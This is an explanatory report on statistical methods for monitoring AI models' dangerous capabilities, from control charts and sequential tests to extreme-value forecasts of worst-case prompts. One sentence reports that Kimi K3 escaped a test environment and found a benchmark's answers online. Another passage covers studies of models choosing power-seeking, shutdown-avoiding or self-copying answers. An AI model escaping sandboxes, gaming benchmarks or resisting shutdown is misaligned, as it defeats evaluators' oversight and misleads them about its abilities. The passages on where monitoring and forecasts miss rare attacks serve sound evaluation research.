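In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the last stage of training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot tests hacking skill by giving the model a short hint and both the source code and the compiled program of real software such as the Linux kernel. The model then has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choosing. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%,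 according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

Suppose an evaluator tracks this score with an *exponentially weighted moving average*:

new average = 0.2 × newest score + 0.8 × old average.

Starting from 33.3%, the average after K3.1 Pro is only about 43%. If every later version also scored 81%, the average would not come within five points of that score until the eleventh release. Such heavy smoothing makes sense when a skill is stable and scores vary mostly by chance, but a new round of training can change the skill.

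### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories and hospitals use *control charts* to distinguish real changes from chance variation. The simplest, the single-point or *Shewhart chart*, compares each new result with a baseline and raises an alarm if the result is more than three standard errors from it. Earlier results affect only the baseline.

The scores published for Moonshot's test, including 85.7% for a rival DeepSeek model, are all multiples of 1/21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks and a baseline of 33.3%, the standard error is 10.3 percentage points and the alarm limit is 64%. K3.1 Pro's score is 4.6 standard errors above the baseline, so the chart raises an alarm immediately. In a long series, the smoothed average varies only a third as much as single scores, so it needs a tighter limit of 43.6%. The average falls just below that limit.

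The drop from 90.5% to 81% is a difference of two tasks out of 21. Two equally skilled models would show a gap at least that large in that direction about a third of the time, so the drop is weak evidence that removing the material reduced the model's skill. The rise from seven solved tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.002).

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from several results. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the version that England's healthcare regulator used. With *z* as the number of standard errors between the newest result and the baseline,

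new sum = the larger of 0 and [old sum + *δ* × (*z* − *δ*/2)].

Here *δ* is the size of the shift the chart is meant to detect. The regulator set *δ* to 2, so the sum rises only when a result is more than one standard error above the baseline. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give default thresholds of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm.

The table shows which new version would trigger each chart if the scores had no noise.

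| Change from the baseline | Single-point chart | Smoothed average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 4.6 standard errors and stays there | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Rises by 1.5 standard errors and stays there | Never | 5th | 5th |
| Rises by another 0.5 standard errors each time | 7th | 5th | 5th |

The single-point chart is enough to detect large jumps, while the cumulative sum also detects small lasting shifts and slow drift. Setting *δ* to 1 would let the cumulative sum detect a lasting rise of one standard error, but only at the tenth version, and would make it detect the Kimi jump one version late.

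Every chart can still miss slow drift if the evaluator compares each version only with the one before it. A model that gains half a standard error with every release never looks much different from its predecessor. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore compare a hospital with its own past, with other hospitals, and with a level they consider just tolerable. An AI evaluator can similarly compare each version with a fixed limit as well as with the previous version.

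### Updating the evidence after every run

Companies release only a few versions of a model each year, so a chart that needs five versions takes a long time to detect a jump. Individual runs arrive much faster. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* during the Second World War to judge evidence as it comes in. The test compares two possible rates and updates a score after every run until the score reaches one of two boundaries.

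In the 3-in-50 example, suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish an ordinary rate of 0.5% from a dangerous rate of 5%, with a 1% chance of error in each direction. The steps are:

1. Start at zero.
2. After a hit, add ln(0.05/0.005), or 2.30, because a hit is ten times as probable at the dangerous rate.
3. After a clean run, add ln(0.95/0.995), which is −0.046.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. Accept the ordinary rate if it falls to −4.60. Otherwise, do another run.

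Three hits in 50 runs give

3 × 2.303 − 47 × 0.0463 = 4.73,

which is just over the alarm boundary. The record is about 114 times as probable at 5% as at 0.5%. A model with no hits passes after 100 runs. One hit after 50 clean runs brings the score back almost exactly to zero.

The sequential test needs about 80 runs on average for a model with a 5% rate and about 130 for one with a 0.5% rate. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 230 for the same error rates. But either result is about equally likely for a model exactly at the 2% release limit, because its score has almost no tendency to rise or fall.

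The score contains no prior, so nothing pulls it toward the group average. An alarm therefore doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous. If only one model in 200 had a rate of 5% and the others had a rate of 0.5%, three hits in 50 runs would leave a 36% chance that the model is dangerous. The 1% error rate also doesn't account for testing twenty models. Dividing it by twenty raises the alarm boundary to about 7.6, which that record doesn't reach.

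### Monitoring that never stops

Wald's test ends with a decision, but a company may want to keep monitoring a model after release, when its behavior can change because of an update or a new kind of task. A running total would then let old clean runs offset new hits. After 2,000 clean runs the score would be about −93, and if the hit rate then rose to 5%, it would take about 1,300 more runs for the score to return to zero. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn against methods that "build up credit" in this way.

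The cumulative sum avoids the problem because it can't fall below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a version for patients with different risks. If a patient's expected risk of death is *p* and the chart is meant to detect odds of death *R* times as high, then

score for a death = ln[*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)]

score for a survival = ln[1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)].

With *p* = 0.5% and *R* = 10.5, a hit adds 2.30 to the score and a miss subtracts 0.046, as in Wald's test. An evaluator could give each task its own *p*, so that a hit counts for less on a task where hits are common.

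*R* determines what size of jump the chart detects quickly. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) describes a chart designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would be in poor condition. With *R* = 1.5 and an ordinary rate of 0.5%, a hit adds only 0.40. If the rate jumped to 5%, this chart would take about 260 runs to reach 4.60, while the chart set for the larger jump would take at most about 80.

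Continuous monitoring will also eventually produce false alarms. With the boundary at 4.60, the chart would raise one about once every 7,000 runs of an ordinary model. At a million runs a day, that is more than 100 false alarms a day, so a company monitoring a widely used model would need a much higher boundary.

### Repeated looks and stopping rules

An evaluator who repeats an ordinary significance test after each run, and stops at the first significant result, gets too many false alarms. With an ordinary rate of 0.5% and a cutoff of 0.05, the test flags one hit in the first 10 runs, two in the first 71 or three in the first 164. The chance of at least one false alarm therefore grows from 4.9% after 10 runs to 8.5% after 71 and 11% after 164.

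Clinical trials have the same problem because independent safety boards review the results while a trial is running. The trial's statisticians usually decide in advance how many times the board will look and what p-value cutoff applies each time, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at, say, 5%. For five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's rule uses a cutoff of about 0.016 every time, while the O'Brien-Fleming rule starts at about 0.00001 and rises to about 0.04 at the last look. Boards often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and they can depart from the rule when other evidence justifies it.

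Pocock's rule seems better suited to detecting dangerous behavior. The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early, which is useful when a trial might end too soon on a lucky result but a drawback when early evidence points to danger. An evaluator who plans to check the results after 50, 100 and 150 runs should set the cutoffs before the first run.

Wald's test already allows for a look after every run, but the evaluator has to choose one dangerous rate in advance. Drug- and vaccine-safety analysts often don't know how much a product might increase a risk. They can use *MaxSPRT*, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for this purpose. At each look, it compares the ordinary rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best, namely the observed fraction. (If that fraction is at or below the ordinary rate, the score is zero.)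 For *h* hits in *n* runs and an ordinary rate *p*₀,

score = *h* × ln[(*h*/*n*)/*p*₀] + (*n* − *h*) × ln[(1 − *h*/*n*)/(1 − *p*₀)].

Three hits in 50 runs score 4.78, slightly more than in Wald's test, because the method uses whichever rate gives the highest score. To compensate, analysts calculate an alarm boundary for the longest period they plan to monitor. They may also require a minimum number of events, since a single hit on the first run would score 5.3. If the evaluator plans at most 100 runs and requires at least two hits, an ordinary model has about a 0.5% chance of reaching 4.78 at any point. Three hits in 50 runs would therefore raise an alarm at the 1% level.

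### How early the charts would have caught Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a cumulative sum chart could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985. The public inquiry counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, and the 65th died in January 1986. An alarm then might have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths.

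In practice nobody was collecting the necessary data. Researchers who later tested whether such monitoring was feasible could obtain suitable records only from 1993 onward. According to an estimate in evidence to the later Thirlwall Inquiry into deaths in an English hospital's neonatal unit, the chart based on those records would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

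The feasibility study covered 1,009 doctors, 12 of whom crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same false-alarm rate, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged nearly 300 apparently innocent ones over seven years. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts only to decide whom to investigate.

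By 2007, England's healthcare regulator was using this kind of monitoring, running cumulative sum charts on deaths across the country's hospitals. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust began to trigger alerts for several conditions in the middle of that year. The trust repeatedly blamed errors in its records, and a formal investigation did not begin until March 2008. The investigation found sustained excess deaths and serious organizational failures. In a later analysis of the trust's stroke deaths, Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the charts would have raised an alert in the third quarter of 2007 and an alarm in the first quarter of 2008.

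Most alerts were less serious. The regulator received 85 between August 2007 and July 2008 and followed up 42 of them with the hospitals. AI companies can also find innocent explanations for an alarming result, such as a faulty test or a mistaken grader, so it helps to decide beforehand who will check the explanation and how long they will have.

### Gaps in testing

A chart can detect a jump only if someone runs the right test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model what happens when tests are missing in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous capabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and let AI systems advance one level per time step. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so there is no averaging. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

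Tests at each level have a detection rate. If the rate is constant over a stretch of the scale, the chance that the tests miss everything in that stretch is

exp(−detection rate × length of the stretch).

Bova and colleagues put the danger threshold at level 5 and compare strong testing with weak testing, which has a quarter of the detection rate. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. When testing continues at the same rate up to level 10, the expected delay in detecting a crossing is 0.5 time steps with strong testing and 1.5 with weak testing. Weak testing misses the crossing entirely with probability exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

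They then reduce the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built tests for more advanced dangers. The weak tests now miss the crossing with probability exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%, while the strong ones miss it about 10% of the time. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing can exceed 80% for both. The expected delay with weak testing falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average leaves out crossings that the tests never detect.

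Evaluators may also be caught unprepared if they test only for the most advanced dangers, because with few tests below the threshold they can't see a model approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition shortens the time for testing, and that surprises are more likely when evaluators observe only a few large advances.

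The Kimi release fits that warning. According to Maier, Moonshot found that hacking skill rose steadily as it scaled up the last stage of training, so the jump between releases was a gradual increase inside the company. If evaluators tested the unfinished model at intervals, they could respond to several smaller increases before release.

Outside evaluators often have to wait longer. In its summer 2026 report on AI trends, AISI planned to give Kimi K3 the same hacking tests as two earlier models once Moonshot published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, gives July 16 as the release date and July 27 as the planned date for the weights. It provided some information earlier, but any test that has to wait for public weights comes too late to prevent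 their release, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

The numbers in Bova and colleagues' model are illustrative rather than measured. They acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations and that using a single scale is a strong simplification. The model is more useful for showing where a gap does the most damage than for predicting how long a real delay will be.

### When the test changes with the model

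All these charts assume that successive scores measure the same thing. AI evaluators often break this assumption because old tests become too easy and new models come with new tools. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test that the model took with the company's own agent software. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reported a score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ran most of its coding tests with Anthropic's Claude Code. Charting the two Terminal-Bench scores together would mix changes in the model with changes in the test and the software.

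Allowing more attempts can create an apparent jump even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 33% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. With three attempts per task, it would solve 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, of the tasks. Cheating can also raise a score. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

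When a test has to change, the evaluator can run the old model on the new test with the new tools and use that score as the baseline. Keeping some old tasks also helps, unless the model already solves nearly all of them. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so a further jump in skill might barely show. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator has to start a new chart and judge each score against a fixed limit until there is a new baseline.

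## Forecasting the worst case with extreme value theory

Control charts, like the other methods so far, evaluate a model on runs that have already happened. After release, a model may receive billions of prompts, and a test of a few thousand will probably contain none of the most dangerous ones. An evaluator can still try to forecast how dangerous those prompts will be from the riskiest prompts in the test, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a group. Hydrologists can use the same theory to estimate the size of a rare flood from a few decades of river records.

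### Why the highest values need their own theory

The average of many independent measurements nearly always follows a bell curve, regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. An evaluator can therefore estimate the average and its uncertainty without knowing much about the tail. But the highest measurement depends almost entirely on the tail, so two models can have the same average risk and the same spread even if the worst prompt in a million is harmless for one and disastrous for the other.

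Tails nevertheless tend to take one of a few forms. *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso* (Yoshida, Momoki and Kawano, 2026) reviews the theory behind two methods that use this fact. With *block maxima*, an analyst divides the data into equal blocks, such as years of river levels or batches of 1,000 prompts, and keeps only the highest value in each. For most common distributions, as the blocks grow, the probability that the rescaled maximum is below *z* approaches exp[−(1 + *ξz*)^(−1/*ξ*)].

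Block maxima waste data, because the second-highest value in one block may be higher than the maximum of another. With *peaks over a threshold*, the analyst keeps every value above a high threshold and studies the *excess*, the amount by which each value is above it. If the threshold is high enough, the excesses approximately follow the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

probability that an excess is larger than *y* = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

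The scale *σ* sets the typical size of an excess. The shape *ξ* is the same number in both formulas, and its sign determines what happens far out in the tail:

- If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy. The probability falls only as a power of *y*, so an excess can be many times larger than any seen so far.
- If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*), and every further step of the same length divides the probability by the same factor.
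- If *ξ* is negative, the tail stops at an upper limit, *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold.

The table shows how large an excess has to be before only a given share of excesses is larger, with *σ* = 1.

| Share of excesses that are larger | *ξ* = −0.5 | *ξ* = 0 | *ξ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 61 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 630 |

The first and last columns differ by a factor of three in the top row and by a factor of more than 300 in the bottom row. A small sample contains only excesses like those in the top row, but the forecast is about those in the bottom row.

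### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

A single run of a prompt shows only whether a hit occurred, while the prompt's elicitation probability also shows how close it came to producing one. A prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will look harmless in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. Their method has four steps:

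1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, take the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and convert that score back to a probability.

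The score can be any number, positive or negative, so the extended line always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have a tail with shape zero. Jones and colleagues note that many distributions have such tails, though the theory also allows the other two shapes. In a plain-language summary, they compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

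For a simple example with only two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Prompt | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
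| One in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| One in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

If the other test prompts fall on the same line, running each of the 1,000 prompts once has only about a one-in-6,000 chance of producing a hit. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a hit about once every 60 uses.

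Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely each prompt was to produce one specific dangerous answer. They did this for two Claude models, both before and after safety training. They then used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

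They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one hit from running each of *n* prompts once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

### How the ordinary prompts distort a forecast

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to *all* the test scores and used it to calculate the highest score to expect. They call this the log-normal method, because −ln *p* follows a log-normal distribution when the scores follow a bell curve. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

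| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, the line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%, and the bell curve's underestimates were larger. This difference matters more for a release decision than the average errors do.

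The bell curve fails for much the same reason that partial pooling hides a dangerous model. In the 3-in-50 example, nineteen ordinary models largely determine how far the twentieth model's estimate moves. Here, 990 ordinary prompts largely determine the curve's mean and spread, and the ten riskiest prompts barely affect either. Suppose the 1,000 scores in the worked example follow a Gumbel distribution, the standard curve for maxima with shape zero, whose upper tail is the straight line in the table. A bell curve with the same mean and spread fits most of the prompts reasonably well, but it puts the one-in-100,000 prompt at about 0.002%. That is lower than the highest value among the first 1,000 prompts, 0.01%, and far below the correct figure of 1.7%.

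Raising the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 lowered the line's average error for the worst prompt by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the bell curve's by only 0.08. With the extra prompts, the line was fitted to ten points further out in the tail, while the bell curve mostly described ordinary prompts more precisely.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. The forecasts were better when the test was larger. With 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

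The method also worked for some misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, versus 12 for the bell curve's. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined ten questions into a single measure. A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do in a long task with real tools.

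In all of these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, and that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

### What can go wrong beyond the last tested prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of this forecast come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for many tails,

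forecast score − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The *rank term* is chance error in the positions of the ten highest scores. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,001 score, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. Mainly for this reason, the fitted line tends to be too steep and the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast for 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000 is on average the right forecast for about 460,000. This bias probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove the bias by assigning the ten scores slightly different ranks, but the chance variation remains.

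The *curvature term* appears when the tail bends. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they level off. An evaluator with enough prompts may be able to see the bend and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, which allows for it.

The *occupancy term* comes from a rare kind of prompt that is present in deployment and absent from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that gets a hit half the time. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts contains none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one, is

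0.9999^1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^100,000) ≈ 90%.

The evaluator in the worked example would then forecast a worst case of 1.7% when the true figure is 50%. A better curve would not help. Suppose a second model resists the trick but otherwise behaves identically. When the test doesn't include the trick, both models produce the same 1,000 scores, so any method that uses only those scores must give both the same forecast, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

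This also limits what we can conclude from a successful forecast on similar prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for about 5,400 unseen prompts, based on about 2,300 tested ones. The prompts were 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, split at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups and the unseen prompts contained almost no new kinds of request.

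Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a large collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

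These figures are pessimistic because forty-four is a very small test and choosing the worst deployment size for each model selects the largest errors. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm. In another analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum tried five scores on WildChat data with 5,000 test prompts, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. One of the four was nearly the same offensive-word score, for the smallest Qwen3 model. Its average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. So an evaluator can't correct these forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

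### Retraining the model to make the forecast accurate

No forecaster can use information that the test doesn't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large deployment group. They fit the line to the test group, measure its error in predicting the deployment group's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

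A model could also make the forecast accurate by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast error fell while the highest elicitation probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

The main language-model test is a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimized against that model, so a test group of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment group of 891 usually contains at least one. Retraining reduced the average squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to lower its risk reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards. Both kinds of training lowered the worst prompt's probability of revealing the password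 by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The risk score covers only the first word of a reply, so training might have taught the model to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model had leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

In the first attempts on real WildChat prompts, forecasts improved, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those results. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

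Retraining brings the rare prompts closer to the line that the common prompts establish, but the developer must already have examples of the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of prompts that had appeared in training. The method could make repeated small tests of a model more trustworthy, but it does not protect against a trick that nobody has collected.

### How many prompts it takes to measure a tail's shape

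If a straight line may be wrong, an evaluator could estimate the shape *ξ* from the data and use it to determine the curve. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how unreliable such estimates can be. Zhou had models complete sentences from a standard set of toxicity prompts, and a program called Detoxify rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Zhou then estimated the shape from the highest 5% of ratings.

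In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a small Qwen model with a copy given noisy inputs. The estimated tail shape was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, which would suggest that noise makes the tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009 rather than 0.28.

The pilot had only 100 ratings above the threshold for each version. For two shapes near *ξ*, each estimated from *k* excesses, the standard error of the difference is approximately

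(1 + *ξ*) × √(2/*k*).

With *ξ* around 0.83 and *k* = 100, the standard error is 0.26, so the pilot's striking result was about one standard error. A conventional goodness-of-fit test did not reveal a problem, because a curve can fit 100 points well and still have the wrong shape. Zhou calculates that an evaluator needs at least 1,570 excesses per model, or about 31,400 prompts with a 5% threshold, to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many.

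In the larger sample, all four models Zhou tested had estimated shapes between 0.9 and 1.2. Shapes that high imply very heavy tails, which are impossible for a rating that can't exceed 1. Detoxify gives many very different toxic texts almost the same rating, just below 1, and this bunching distorts the fit. For one model, moving the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed the estimated shape from 1.2 to −1.0.

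Zhou then converted the ratings to log-odds, which have no upper limit. At the top 1%, the four shape parameters now ranged from about 0 to −0.18, and the curve fitted the data from all four models. The heavy tails had come from the scale of the ratings. Jones and colleagues' score also has no upper limit, so it avoids this problem.

The choice of threshold can create a false finding too. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At one threshold, one pair seemed to differ clearly in shape, by 0.14, but the result disappeared at the neighboring thresholds. An evaluator who had looked only at that threshold, or had picked the most interesting of the five, would have reported a difference the data do not support.

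After all the checks, no pair of models showed a reliable difference in tail shape. This is only weak evidence that the shapes are the same, because just one pair was similar enough in other respects for the comparison Zhou wanted, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the minimum of 0.1 that Zhou had set in advance. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust a tail shape estimated from a few hundred prompts. The average of the worst tenth of scores is a simpler way to compare models and doesn't require estimating the shape.

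### Pooling the shape across models

Partial pooling looks attractive again here because twenty models together supply twenty times as many excesses as one. If the evaluator in the worked example uses the top 5% of each model's 1,000 scores, each model has 50 excesses, and the standard error of its estimated shape parameter is about 0.14. With the threshold and scale fixed, moving the shape by one standard error either lowers the forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt from 1.7% to 0.05% or raises it to 36%. Pooling the shape over twenty models cuts the standard error to about 0.03 and narrows the forecast range to between 0.7% and 3.8%.

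Hydrologists have long dealt with this tradeoff. In the *index flood* method, they assume that all the rivers in a region have the same flood distribution except for a scale factor, so the rivers share one shape. *A Regional Bayesian POT Model for Flood Frequency Analysis* (Ribatet, Sauquet and colleagues, 2008) compares this complete pooling with separate estimates for each river and with partial pooling, in which the other rivers supply a prior. It uses records of 22 to 37 years from 14 French measuring stations.

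At one station, the last 15 years of records included an exceptionally large flood. The index flood method rated that flood as far rarer than the other methods did, because the flood was extreme for the region but not for that river. Partial pooling gave nearly the same curve as the station's full record. At another station, Ribatet and colleagues estimated the 20-year flood from only five years of data. The typical error was 39% using only the station's own data, 27% with complete pooling and 8% with partial pooling.

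Partial pooling did much worse at that station, with a typical error of 25%, when the researchers used a smaller and more uniform group of eight stations. Because the stations in the group agreed closely, the prior was overconfident, and it was wrong about the usual size of floods on this river. Its estimate of the shape was less of a problem. With more than 15 years of data, the station's own record did about as well as partial pooling.

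Many analysts pool the shape more heavily than the other parameters because it is the hardest to estimate. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) uses a single shape for all observations and lets the remaining parameters vary. According to *Bayesian regional flood frequency analysis for large catchments* (2018), Norwegian guidance sets the shape to zero for any station with less than 50 years of data. Jones and colleagues' straight line implies a shape of zero for every model.

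Using a shared shape for all models can hide the one dangerous model an evaluator is looking for, much as shrinkage toward the average does. Suppose nineteen models have a shape of zero and the twentieth has a shape of 0.3, with the same threshold and scale as in the worked example. The average shape is 0.015. Using that average, the forecast for the twentieth model's one-in-100,000 prompt is 2.5%, compared with 98% using its true shape.

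The damage is smaller than when an evaluator pools the rates themselves, because each model keeps its own threshold and scale. A model that is riskier across the board still gets a higher forecast, but pooling hides a model whose risk grows unusually fast as prompts become rarer. The test may contain a hint of this, since the twentieth model's one-in-1,000 prompt would have an elicitation probability of about 0.7%, compared with 0.01% for the others. To look for it, an evaluator can check whether a model's highest scores are above the pooled curve.

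Some methods try to exempt exceptional members from shrinkage automatically. Yoshida and colleagues developed one for rainfall at 996 sites in Japan that pulls the shapes of linked sites together but removes the pull between two sites whose separate estimates are far apart, much as a limited-translation rule protects a distant score. Ribatet, Sauguet and colleagues (2008), in *Usefulness of the Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Model*, instead assign some probability to one fixed regional shape and the rest to other shapes, which resembles the mixture prior for dangerous models.

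Neither approach works well with only 50 excesses per model. The difference between two estimated shapes then has a standard error of about 0.2, so evaluators will often mistake a model with a shape of 0.3 for an ordinary one, and sometimes mistake an ordinary model for an exceptional one. With so little data, it seems better to pool the shape across models and also publish the forecast for a heavier tail, such as *ξ* = 0.3. If the two forecasts lead to different release decisions, the evaluator needs more prompts, preferably including new kinds of attack.

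## Estimating rates too low for ordinary sampling

Forecasts of the worst prompt start from elicitation probabilities that may be as low as one in a million, which an evaluator can't realistically measure by sampling answers and counting the dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one specific dangerous answer, but a model can usually give the same dangerous information in many wordings.

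If a behavior occurs at a small rate *p*, the expected number of occurrences in *n* independent runs is *np*, with a typical chance error of about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*np*), and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or 100/*p* runs. That is about 5,000 runs for a rate of 2%, a million for a rate of one in 10,000, and 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

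With far fewer runs, the evaluator will almost always see no hits. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that this result can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The evaluator needs a different way of collecting data, because reanalyzing the same runs doesn't help. The rule of three gives the same upper bound for both rates, and partial pooling gives the same estimate.

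### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Such low rates matter because people can ask a model the same thing many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at every step, then drew 10,000 random answers. Another model graded the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

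| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

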